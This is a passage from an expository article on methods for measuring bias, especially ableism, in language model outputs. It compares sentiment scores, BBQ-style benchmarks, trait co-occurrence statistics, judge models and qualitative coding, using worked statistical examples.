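| Gender polarity (three versions) | 1,020 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 85% to 91% |
| Toxicity | 152 | 0.58 | 80% |
| Sentiment (VADER) | 1,960 | 0.52 | 81% |

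VADER's 81% accuracy on sentiment is only about five percentage points higher than a program would get by labelling every text neutral, since the other published figures imply that people called about 76% of the texts neutral. VADER found only 53% of the texts that people considered negative, and people agreed with only 46% of its negative labels.

BOLD's main result on gender compares the rates of these negative labels, which VADER gave to 6.9% of the texts about men and 4.7% of those about women. If more than half of such labels are wrong, a slightly higher error rate for one gender could produce much of the gap. Regard showed the opposite pattern for GPT-2, with negative regard in 33.0% of texts about women and 27.9% of texts about men.

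For race, the sentiment, toxicity and regard scores mostly showed gaps in the same direction. The share of texts with negative sentiment was 8.2% for African Americans and between 4.9% and 7.5% for the other three groups. The share of toxic texts was also highest for African Americans, but it was only 0.3%, so it depends on very few texts. The differences in negative regard between African and European Americans were around one percentage point or less, except in the original Wikipedia sentences, where it was 1.3 points. The agreement between scores is better evidence of a gap than a single score would be, but the gap may be very small.

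### Questions with a correct answer

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, uses multiple-choice questions instead of a sentiment analyser. Each item describes two people from different groups, asks a question about them and offers three answers, one of which is "unknown". In an ambiguous item, the text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. For example, an old man and a young man talk in a park, and the question is which of them has trouble remembering things. A second version adds the missing information, so researchers can see whether a model gives the stereotyped answer even when the text contradicts it.

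For ambiguous items, the bias score is

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \left( 2\,\frac{n_s}{n} - 1 \right) ,$$

where *n* is the number of answers other than "unknown" and $n_s$ is the number of those that match the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions, chooses the stereotyped person 15 times and the other person 5 times. The part in brackets is 0.5, and the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A model that always answers "unknown" scores zero.

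Recent models come close to that. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) tested 30 models in *Bias Similarity Measurement* and multiplied the scores by 100. GPT-2 scored 72.4 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.2. Training to follow instructions cut the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 18.6 to 1.4, though the score of a smaller Llama 3.2 model rose from 12.0 to 15.7.

A score near zero on BBQ may only mean that a model has learned when to abstain. Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, a similar test without the "unknown" option, and models that had abstained on BBQ leaned towards gender stereotypes. This shows that BBQ, like averaged sentiment, has a ceiling effect, but it doesn't prove that the models are strongly biased, because forced choices can exaggerate a slight preference.

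*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan et al., 2026) replaces the group names in BBQ questions with indirect cues. For example, the old man and the young man become Person A, who has wrinkles, and Person B, who has smooth skin. To check the cues, the researchers asked 110 people which group each one brought to mind, and kept the 60 of 140 cues on which people agreed. None of the cues for race passed, so the test does not cover race.

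The table shows results for ambiguous items, with bias on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Models | Correct, group named | Correct, cues only | Bias, group named | Bias, cues only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight open-weight models (mean) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

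When the text contained only indirect cues, the open-weight models guessed more often and became more biased. GPT-5 mini also guessed far more often, but its bias score didn't rise. The headline result, that bias is six times as high with indirect cues, therefore applies only to the open-weight models. The three commercial models answered only 600 questions each.

When the added details were irrelevant, such as a blue pen, the open-weight models still chose "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the extra sentences alone don't explain the guessing. But a model may treat a relevant detail as a hint. If a text mentions only that one person has wrinkles and the question is who has trouble remembering things, the wrinkles look like the intended clue. Vedula and colleagues removed questions with a direct link between cue and answer, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

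Caste had the highest bias in the open-weight models, at 0.60, compared with 0.11 for religion. When the prompt included five worked examples, average bias fell from 0.31 to 0.06, but caste bias was still 0.23. A developer who tested only gender, which had the lowest bias, would have missed the caste bias.

### Words and traits that set groups apart

BBQ can only find stereotypes that its writers thought of. A comparison of word frequencies can find unexpected ones, such as the missing careers and dinners in the posts that chatbots wrote as disabled people. The researcher counts how often each word appears in two groups' texts and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. A common statistic is the difference in log-odds divided by its standard error:

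$$z_w = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p_a}{1-p_a} - \ln \dfrac{p_b}{1-p_b}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_a} + \dfrac{1}{c_b}}} .$$

Here $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the number of times a word appears in each group's texts, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are its shares of all the words in those texts. Suppose "inclusive" appears 40 times in 50,000 words about disabled people and 5 times in 50,000 words about people in general. The difference in log-odds is about 2.08 and its standard error is 0.47, so *z* is 4.4. The usual threshold of 1.96 is too low here, because in a test of 5,000 words about 250 would pass it by chance.

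*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to characters' traits instead of words. The researchers prompted 23 models for stories of about 200 words in ten languages, such as a story about a person with a low income looking for a job. Each prompt fixed one trait and left the others open. Three language models then extracted the main character's other traits, such as education, religion and occupation, from more than 650,000 stories. The researchers kept pairs of traits that occurred together at least twice as often as they would if unrelated.

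With all languages pooled, this produced 784 pairs. A panel of 247 UK residents judged 118 of them harmful and the rest benign. In stories from all 23 models, characters with low incomes had only a basic education 2.6 times as often as expected, and characters in poor health had a disability 2.6 times as often. The raters considered both pairs harmful. Even the least biased models produced 20 to 30 harmful pairs.

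A statistical test can show that two traits go together but not whether the link is harmful. People still have to judge each pair, because some links are harmless, such as children being students or farmers living in the countryside. The UK panel may also have missed why some pairs are hurtful in other languages, such as Hindi. And comparing groups can't reveal what is missing from every group's stories.

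### Tone, regard and answer quality

A language model can also rate the text. In AccessEval, Panda and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to rate the quality of answers from 1 to 10, for questions that did or did not mention a disability. VADER and a regard classifier scored the same answers, so the study shows whether three different kinds of measure detect the same problems.

The next table gives the share of pairs in which the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% worse.

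| Subject | Regard | VADER | Judge model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Finance | 63% | 47% | 40% |
| Healthcare | 51% | 56% | 43% |
| Hospitality | 50% | 66% | 35% |
| Media | 60% | 52% | 41% |
| Technology | 62% | 50% | 48% |

Finance was the worst subject by regard and the best by VADER, and hospitality was the reverse, so the choice of measure would change which subject someone fixed first. Across subjects, regard and VADER have a correlation of −0.91, although Panda and colleagues conclude that the three measures do not correlate.

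VADER and regard agree more about types of disability than about models. Answers about hearing and mobility did badly on both measures, while answers about mental health had the smallest share of drops on both. The correlation between the two measures is 0.59 across the nine types but −0.17 across the 21 models, so they would rank the models quite differently.

It is hard to decide which measure to trust. VADER found a drop in 47% of the finance pairs, but nearly half would show a drop by chance, so there may be no real change in tone. The regard classifier was not trained on disability and may be unreliable here. Of the three, only the judge can recognise useless advice, such as suggesting captions to a blind person.

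A judge model needs checking as well. Panda and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.84 between Qwen's scores and human ratings. But the published *p*-values for the three judges they tried, including GPT-4o, imply that each was compared with human ratings on only about ten data points. That is enough to show that the judges have some accuracy, but not that they are equally accurate for every disability.

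In a much larger comparison by Le Jeune and colleagues, models and people rated how harmful the pairs of traits in the stories were. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings was 0.62. The models underestimated harm related to income and social position and overestimated harm related to gender. A judge model, like a sentiment analyser, can therefore distort comparisons between groups.

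### Harms in hiring conversations

Positive text can be demeaning in recognisable ways, which Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to count in *ABLEIST*. They asked six models to write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a school teacher or software engineer. The 47 candidate profiles varied in disability, gender, nationality and caste. Each model wrote five conversations for each combination of profile and job, making 2,820 in total.

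Their eight categories come from disability studies. One is inspiration porn. Another is "tokenism", valuing a candidate because they help the company meet its diversity goals. "Superhumanization" covers supposed special talents, such as an autistic engineer's ability to write code without bugs. The other five include treating the candidate as helpless and worrying about how parents or clients will react.

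Four experts with experience of disability reviewed the categories. The researchers then labelled 165 conversations by hand and used a version of GPT-5 to label the rest. On 100 of the hand-labelled conversations, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 out of 1, depending on the category.

At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. Tokenism, inspiration porn and worries about other people's reactions were 40 to 58 times as common for disabled candidates. These ratios are unstable because only one profile, with 60 conversations, had no stated identity. If a harm appeared in one of those 60 and in nearly all the conversations about disabled candidates, the ratio would be about 58. The gap between 99.7% and 43.3% is more reliable.

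Phutane and colleagues ran four general safety tools on the same conversations: Perspective, Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation tool and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. None scored any conversation above 0.3, the threshold for flagging. The comparison didn't include a sentiment analyser. Averaged sentiment would probably have missed many of these harms too, or even counted them in the candidate's favour, because the models wrote that a disabled teacher "could be inspiring" and praised autistic people's "strengths".

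The categories also show an effect of combined identities, which averaged sentiment did not show in BERT. Adding a marginalised gender or caste to a disability raised the average level of inspiration porn, tokenism and superhumanization by 10% to 51%, compared with 6% for dominant identities such as "man" or "Brahmin".

The main objection is that the categories involve contestable judgements. One example of harm is the remark that, with the right tools, disabled people can be as productive as anyone else. Phutane and colleagues count this as "technoableism" because it treats disability as something for technology to fix, but some readers will consider it a fair comment. They also count mentions of screen readers as a sign of this harm, and all the models mentioned them when discussing blind candidates. AccessEval, however, took marks off answers about blind people that left screen readers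 out. Both can be right, since advising a blind person and discussing a blind applicant serve different purposes, so neither set of criteria works everywhere.

The 43.3% figure for candidates with no stated identity is another reason for caution. Either the categories also cover some ordinary talk about applicants, or the rater gives a fair number of false positives.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

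In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether a developer can use short tests of gender and occupation bias to choose the least biased model for a real product. The short tests compared the probabilities of words, for example whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for English learners. The researchers used 40 occupations and seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families, and applied the same three formulas for bias to the short tests and the long texts.

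Among the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased in all three short tests, but in only two of the nine combinations of formula and realistic task. Choosing one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine combinations on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

Nine comparisons are too few to prove that short tests have no value. The study also didn't measure sentiment, and its models are now old. But results also differed between the realistic tasks, so replacing a short test with a single realistic one wouldn't have solved the problem. For example, a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still show bias when it writes language exercises. In the 2025 published version, Lum and colleagues conclude more cautiously that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard tests as reliable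 stand-ins for real-world bias.

Developers still relied on such tests. According to Lum and colleagues, Google reported BBQ results for PaLM 2, and Anthropic reported them for Claude. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) tested a code-writing model with BOLD's prompts but scored the text for regard instead of sentiment. It also used a pronoun test, a toxicity test and HONEST, and found that the model produced roughly as much harmful content as the models it was compared with. Because developers use different combinations of tests, readers can seldom compare their results.

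The table compares the main options. The costs are rough and assume that the prompts and word lists already exist.

| Measure | Target | Most sensitive to | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged sentiment | Overall tone | Verbs, group terms, analyser | Very low |
| HONEST | Offensive words | Gaps in the word list, completions kept | Very low |
| Gender polarity | Whom the model pictures in a job | Share of texts with gendered words | Very low |
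| Regard | How a group looks to others | Type of prompt, classifier's training data | Low |
| BBQ | Stereotyped guesses | Whether "unknown" is an option | Low |
| ImplicitBBQ | Stereotyped guesses from indirect cues | Choice of cues | Low, but new cues need human checks |
| Distinguishing words or traits | What the texts contain | Prompts, number of texts | Medium, since people must interpret the results |
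| Judge model (AccessEval) | Quality of answers | Choice of judge, criteria | Medium, plus human checks |
| ABLEIST | Specific demeaning patterns | Definitions, choice of judge | Medium, but new categories need experts |
| Realistic tasks | Bias in a particular use | Choice of task | High, since each use needs its own test |

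## Combining scores with qualitative analysis

A sentiment average or a count of hurtful words can show that a model treats two groups differently, but someone has to read the completions to find out how. Qualitative analysis here means reading a sample of completions, sorting them into themes according to written rules, and asking members of the group concerned how they understand the texts. Researchers call the sorting "coding" and the rules a "coding scheme". A good scheme defines each theme precisely enough for a second person to apply it independently.

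Many of the same studies also use topic modelling, which is a statistical method rather than a qualitative one. A program finds words that tend to occur in the same texts and groups them into lists, which researchers call topics. A person still has to name the topics and judge whether they are harmful, preferably with the original sentences at hand.

### Crime, illness and a missing disability

Magee and colleagues ran a topic model on the sentences that GPT-2 and GPT-NEO wrote for three of their prompts. It produced five topics for each prompt, and they published the ten most probable words in each topic.

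| Prompt | Rank by sentiment | Some of the topic words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A blind Muslim man | Among the lowest | police, attack, arrested, killed, mosque, prison |
| A Jewish woman with quadriplegia | Near the middle | hospital, cancer, surgery, doctor, husband, Israel |
| A Buddhist person with Down syndrome | Highest | disability, family, meditation, teaching, belief, difficult |

The scores show only that the sentences about the blind Muslim man are more negative than those about the Jewish woman. "Killed" and "cancer" both lower a sentiment score, so an average can't show that the models wrote about crime in one case and illness in the other. A developer would need to know this, because the sentences about crime likely stem from news reports and those about illness from medical text.

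None of the 50 topic words for the blind Muslim man refers to blindness. This may be partly because Magee and colleagues removed words of four letters or fewer, which excludes "eyes" and "cane". But "sight", "vision" and "braille" could have appeared and didn't. The religious label seems to have determined the subject of the text almost by itself.

The lists don't show whether the man in these sentences is a suspect or a victim. "Arrested" and "sentenced" suggest a suspect, while "beaten" and "stabbed" could describe a victim. One published sample sentence, about a deaf Muslim person, describes an assault victim who sues the city of Melbourne. Sentences about suspects and victims contain similar words and get low scores, but only those about suspects make the person look dangerous.

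Reading the completions can also show that a better score does not reflect less bias. Magee and colleagues tried to raise the score of "A disabled Muslim man" in one GPT-NEO model by placing three examples about "a person" before the prompt. In a test with ten completions, the mean rose from 0.118 to 0.478, close to the 0.504 for "a person". But the new completions followed the examples very closely, so the model was largely repeating text about "a person".

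### Word lists without context

In *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination*, Hassan and colleagues also ran a topic model on the words BERT predicted for the three sets of prompts that combine disability with race, gender or both. For each set, they printed two example topics and ten words described as unique to that set. They pointed out that some of the words are clearly negative, such as "death", "failed", "guilty" and "pain".

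These lists support few conclusions. There are none for the control set or for disability alone, so readers can't tell whether "guilty" and "pain" are related to the group terms. "The person feels" could lead to both words without any group term. Many of the words also seem to match particular verbs, such as "children" with "teaches", "objects" with "perceives" and "died" with "has". A topic may therefore reflect the verb more than the person.

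The "unique" words are also a problem, because 9 of the 30 appear in an example topic for another set. "Safe" is listed as unique to the prompts with disability and race, but it appears in the example topics for both other sets. "Unique" may mean that a word recurs across several topics in only one set, but even then the list is weak evidence of a difference between the sets. Printing whole sentences, such as "The deaf person feels guilty", next to the matching control sentence would have been more useful.

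### Sorting words from comments and biographies

Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a possible source of such associations in human-written text. They used a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and mentions of disability. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were labeled toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection.

They used a log-odds statistic to compare comments that mentioned mental illness with comments that didn't, and then inspected the 100 most over-represented terms by hand. Most of the terms fitted one of five categories: the condition itself, treatment, services such as hospitals, general phrases for groups of people, and social associations. The social terms included "homeless" (12.2), "guns" (8.4) and "drugs" (6.2), where scores above 1.96 are statistically significant. The ten social terms they list average 6.5, slightly more than the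 5.8 for the ten treatment terms.

A sentiment analyser might score "illness" and "guns" as equally negative. Sorting the words by hand separates those that almost any discussion of mental illness needs from those that link it to danger and poverty. But the words alone still don't show what the comments say, since someone who writes "homeless" may be asking for more housing.

The scores also look more certain than they are. Hutchinson and colleagues balanced the sample by repeating the toxic comments about mental illness until they equaled the non-toxic ones in number, so each toxic comment counted almost four times. This could inflate a term's significance score by a factor of up to about 1.9. However, all ten social terms would still score above 1.96 if their published scores were halved.

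In *Investigating Ableism in LLMs through Multi-turn Conversation*, Wu and Ebling (2024) compared words in biographies written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. They asked each model to expand 100 one-sentence biographies to five sentences each. Then they told the model they had forgotten an important detail, such as that the person was deaf or had a mental illness, and asked for a new version. Both versions describe the same person with the same career, which controls for most other differences between the texts.

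For GPT-4o mini, "despite", "challenges" and "resilience" were significantly more common in the new versions of the biographies, which mentioned a disability, for all five types of disability. VADER scores were generally a little higher for these versions, and all the biographies were very positive. Averaged sentiment would therefore suggest that the model had no bias or slightly favoured disabled people. Wu and Ebling conclude instead that the model treats success as surprising in a disabled person.

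That reading is plausible, but it depends on how the sentences are worded. "Despite her deafness" implies that a deaf person's career is unexpected, while "despite a lack of interpreters" attributes the difficulty to circumstances. The design may also exaggerate the effect, because a model that is told it left out an important detail will probably emphasize that detail. A control in which the omitted detail was left-handedness would show how much. Wu and Ebling interpreted the texts themselves, without disabled participants.

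### What disabled readers noticed

In *I wouldn’t say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people talked to a chatbot and discussed its replies. Each conversation began with a request such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task", and the participants then chose the follow-up questions.

Participants rarely called the replies toxic or offensive, but they recognised stereotypes from their own lives and the media. In one story, a man with no legs is tired of people laughing at him, becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs. A sentiment analyser would probably score that ending as positive, but one participant objected that the story equates success with "fixing" a disability. In another story, a little girl carries a wheelchair user across the street.

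Some observations required knowledge many researchers lack. The chatbot gave blind characters a "stick" instead of a white cane, and its stories excluded a wheelchair user from basketball even though wheelchair basketball exists. When participants asked about invisible disabilities, it told a story about a girl with no arms or legs.

One researcher read the transcripts and proposed themes, which the team developed into a scheme of 34 themes in seven categories. Only one person coded each transcript, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The moderator also asked whether replies could be offensive or harmful, which may have encouraged criticism. A larger weakness is that the focus groups saw no stories about non-disabled people, so they can't show whether the chatbot told sad stories about everyone. Comparing sentiment scores with those of a control set could have shown this.

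Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 175 ableist social media comments and 25 others for *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. They had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rate the comments for toxicity from 1 to 10, and compared these ratings with scores from three toxicity classifiers and four language models.

| Rater | Mean toxicity of ableist comments | Rank correlation with disabled people |
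| --- | --- | --- |
| Disabled people | 7.07 | |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 0.36 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.03 | 0.57 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | 0.56 |
| Perspective | 3.34 | 0.36 |

For comparing groups, how a tool ranks texts matters more than its average score. Phutane and colleagues emphasise the classifiers' low means, but two of the classifiers matched disabled people's ranking of the comments at least as closely as any language model did, although their correlations may also include the 25 other comments, which would raise them.

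Flattering comments produced some of the largest disagreements. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a mean score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. A researcher relying on GPT-4 to find demeaning text would have ranked this comment far too low.

The gap between people and software is probably somewhat exaggerated. The human raters received definitions of toxicity and ableism, but the language models did not. Many of the comments came from posts in which disabled people had already complained about them, so disabled raters were likely to object. Only about six or seven disabled people rated each comment.

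### Making free text easier to code

Long answers are harder to code than single comments. Healey, Byrum and colleagues (2025) found this in *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* when they turned BBQ's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Their first coding scheme covered the certainty of each answer, its safety statements, and the amount and quality of its reasoning. Coders needed extensive training, the work took too long, and agreement between coders was poor.

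Coders then compared two answers side by side, with the people's names swapped, and judged only whether the answers were equivalent. In one pair, the model stated outright that a grandfather did not value equal rights, but wrote "it appears that" when the same description applied to the grandson. Few readers would notice that phrase in a single answer.

Software first removes the pairs of answers that people don't need to read. If a question doesn't give enough information to answer it, the software discards a pair when both answers say so and mention neither person. For other questions, it discards pairs that are identical apart from the swapped names. This removed most of the answers. People sort the rest into types of bias, such as naming the stereotyped person outright or claiming not to know while hinting at the stereotype. Healey and colleagues don't report how often people agreed when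 using the new scheme. Comparing pairs also can't detect an answer that demeans both people equally.

A second way to reduce the reading is to rank passages by how typical their wording is of one group. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, had Llama 3.3 write matched stories in Spanish. In one pair, Ana attends a work meeting either as a blind person or as a person with glasses. They grouped phrases that share the same main words, so that "faced several obstacles" and "obstacles she had faced" count together. For each group of phrases *w*, they calculated

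$$B(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{disability})}{P(w \mid \text{control})} ,$$

which is positive when the phrases are more common in the disability stories. The score of a three-sentence passage is the sum of these values, after the removal of rare phrases and of expected ones such as "sign language". Experts then read the passages with the highest scores.

According to the top example, anyone can overcome obstacles with determination and support, and Ana's story became an inspiration to many. In a passage with a very low score, a wheelchair user enjoys the scenery in a park. The phrase "became an inspiration" has a value of 1.57, so it was almost five times as common in the disability stories if the logarithm is natural.

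This approach helps find patterns nobody thought to look for, but so far it is only a proof of concept, and experts have not rated the passages. Adding up the values can rank passages higher simply because they contain more scored phrases. Filtering out expected terms may also hide mistakes in how a model uses them.

### A procedure that combines both

These studies suggest a sequence in which the scores help the researcher choose what to read, and the reading shows how to interpret the scores:

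1. Score all the completions and calculate the group gap for each connecting verb.
2. Choose the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring completions from the verbs with the largest gaps, and add a random sample from all the verbs.
3. Hide the group terms and have at least two people code the texts independently. Members of the group concerned should help to write the scheme, perhaps starting from published categories such as those of ABLEIST.
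4. Calculate how well the coders agree on each theme.
5. Discuss the disagreements, revise the definitions and test them on new completions.
6. Code a fresh random sample with the final scheme, compare the groups, and calculate how each theme affects the sentiment gap.

Completions with extreme scores are useful for discovering themes, but only a random sample can show how common a theme is. A theme that occurs in a proportion *p* of completions will be absent from a random sample of *n* with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a theme in 1% of completions and a sample of 100, that probability is 37%, so a random sample alone would often miss it.

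In this example with invented figures, a company wants to know how its model describes deaf people at work. It generates completions for 14 verbs after "The deaf person" and "The tall person". The overall gap is close to zero, but it is +0.14 after "leads" and −0.12 after "supervises". The lowest-scoring completions after "supervises" often describe colleagues who take over when the deaf person can't cope. The highest-scoring ones after "leads" praise the person for ordinary tasks, such as opening a meeting. The company calls these themes "rescue" and "excessive praise".

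Two coders look for rescue in 200 completions. One finds it in 40 and the other in 44, with 30 in common, so they agree on 176 completions, or 88%. Because the theme is uncommon, they would agree on about 67% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement for two coders, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.668}{1 - 0.668} \approx 0.64 ,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Most of the disagreements turn out to concern interpreters, which one coder counted as rescue. The company's deaf advisers explain that an interpreter is a normal part of a meeting. The new definition therefore requires someone to take over a task that the deaf person could do.

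The coders read 100 random completions for each group using the final scheme. If completions on the same theme have the same average score for both groups, each theme's contribution to the gap between the groups' average scores is that theme's score multiplied by the difference between its shares of the two groups' completions.

| Theme | Deaf | Tall | Mean sentiment | Contribution to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
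| Rescue | 18% | 4% | −0.4 | −0.056 |
| Excessive praise | 20% | 4% | 0.6 | +0.096 |
| Everything else | 62% | 92% | 0.1 | −0.030 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | +0.010 |

The sentiment gap is only 0.01, in favour of deaf people. Yet 38% of the completions about deaf people involve rescue or excessive praise, compared with 8% of those about tall people. This difference of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, or somewhat more if completions for the same verb resemble one another. The average is near zero because two unflattering patterns cancel out. Removing only the negative one from the model would make the average look better for deaf people but leave the excessive praise in place.

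### Cost, judgement and quotation

Qualitative analysis takes time and money. Gadiraju and colleagues paid each participant $450 for about three hours, or roughly $25,000 in total. Collecting short ratings costs much less. Phutane and colleagues paid up to $10 per survey, so their 190 raters cost at most $1,900. If two people each code 200 short completions at a minute per completion, they spend less than seven hours combined. Hassan and colleagues had already checked 211,820 predicted words by hand for grammar, so coding a few hundred of them by theme would have added little work.

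The cheaper methods leave out the discussion in which participants can raise problems the researchers hadn't considered. A company would also have to pay for focus groups again with each new model. It can rerun a sentiment test overnight, but it can't convene 19 focus groups for every update.

Coding also depends on judgement. Written definitions and agreement figures let others check whether coders applied the rules consistently, but not whether the rules are right. If both coders in the example had counted interpreters as rescue, they would have agreed perfectly and still overstated the problem. Hiding the group term from coders helps only partly, because a completion that mentions sign language reveals the group. The researcher can ask coders to guess the group and check whether they code differently when they guess correctly.

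A few striking quotations can make a rare problem look typical. Wu and Ebling write that they often found disabled people presented as a source of inspiration, but they don't give a count. Gadiraju and colleagues counted which disabilities the chatbot mentioned, but not how often its characters needed rescuing. Counting themes in a random sample largely prevents this mistake, especially if the researcher publishes all the coded texts. A random sample can miss rare but severe completions, which may still deserve quotation. In that case, the researcher should report how many texts they searched to find them.

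### When disabled people disagree

Members of a group don't all object to the same things. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist wording in short stories by GPT-4o. Each person read a story about their own type of disability. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.18 for reduced mobility to 0.40 for intellectual and learning disabilities, well below what Sheng and colleagues found for regard. In a follow-up study, a third of the participants objected to a sentence in which a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews.

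The judgements still have some value despite the low agreement. For five of the seven stories, more than half of the readers considered the story as a whole ableist, so they agreed more about the general impression than about the exact words. However, the researchers made this result more likely by generating stories until at least two of three test readers found ableism in them.

Researchers can report the full range of answers instead of a majority label. "A third of blind readers objected" is more informative than "ableist" or "not ableist". But a developer who has these figures still has to decide whether to change the model. Magee and colleagues suggest letting communities vote on training text and rate it. A vote produces a decision, but it can override a minority within the group, such as people with a rare condition.

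Qualitative findings may also depend on who takes part. The participants in the study by Smith and colleagues all had a university degree and some training in diversity or disability issues, and other disabled people may have different priorities. Some participants rejected the exercise. One deaf participant objected to pressure to use a single set of "acceptable" words.

### Can a language model do the coding?

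A language model can code thousands of texts for little money, and people may like the result. Smith and colleagues had 106 other disabled people compare GPT-4o's comments on the stories with a combined version of the human comments from the first study. On average, participants agreed with 72.3% of each version. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's comments, 23.4% preferred the human version, and the rest had no preference.

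This is weaker support for automatic coding than it seems. The human version merged remarks by many people, with GPT-4o drafting the summaries, so participants could be expected to find it wordy and inconsistent. Participants also judged mainly the phrases that each version had marked, which shows whether those phrases were reasonable but not how many problems GPT-4o missed.

False alarms are a particular concern when texts discuss disability. In the study by Phutane and colleagues, one comment explained that a word is a slur and hurts people with dwarfism. Disabled people rated its ableism at 1.33 out of 10, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. Newer models may do better, but errors like this can distort a comparison between groups.

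A researcher can correct for such errors with a sample coded by hand. If the model flags a proportion *q* of a group's texts, finds a proportion *t* of the real cases and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of the other texts, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f} .$$

Suppose the coding model flags 30% of the texts about deaf people and 30% of those about tall people, and finds 80% of the real cases in both groups. If it wrongly flags 20% of the other texts about deaf people but only 5% of those about tall people, the true shares are 17% and 33%, a twofold difference that the equal flag rates hide. As with a sentiment analyser, the researcher has to estimate the errors separately for each group, and the people who code the sample by hand face the same disagreements as before.
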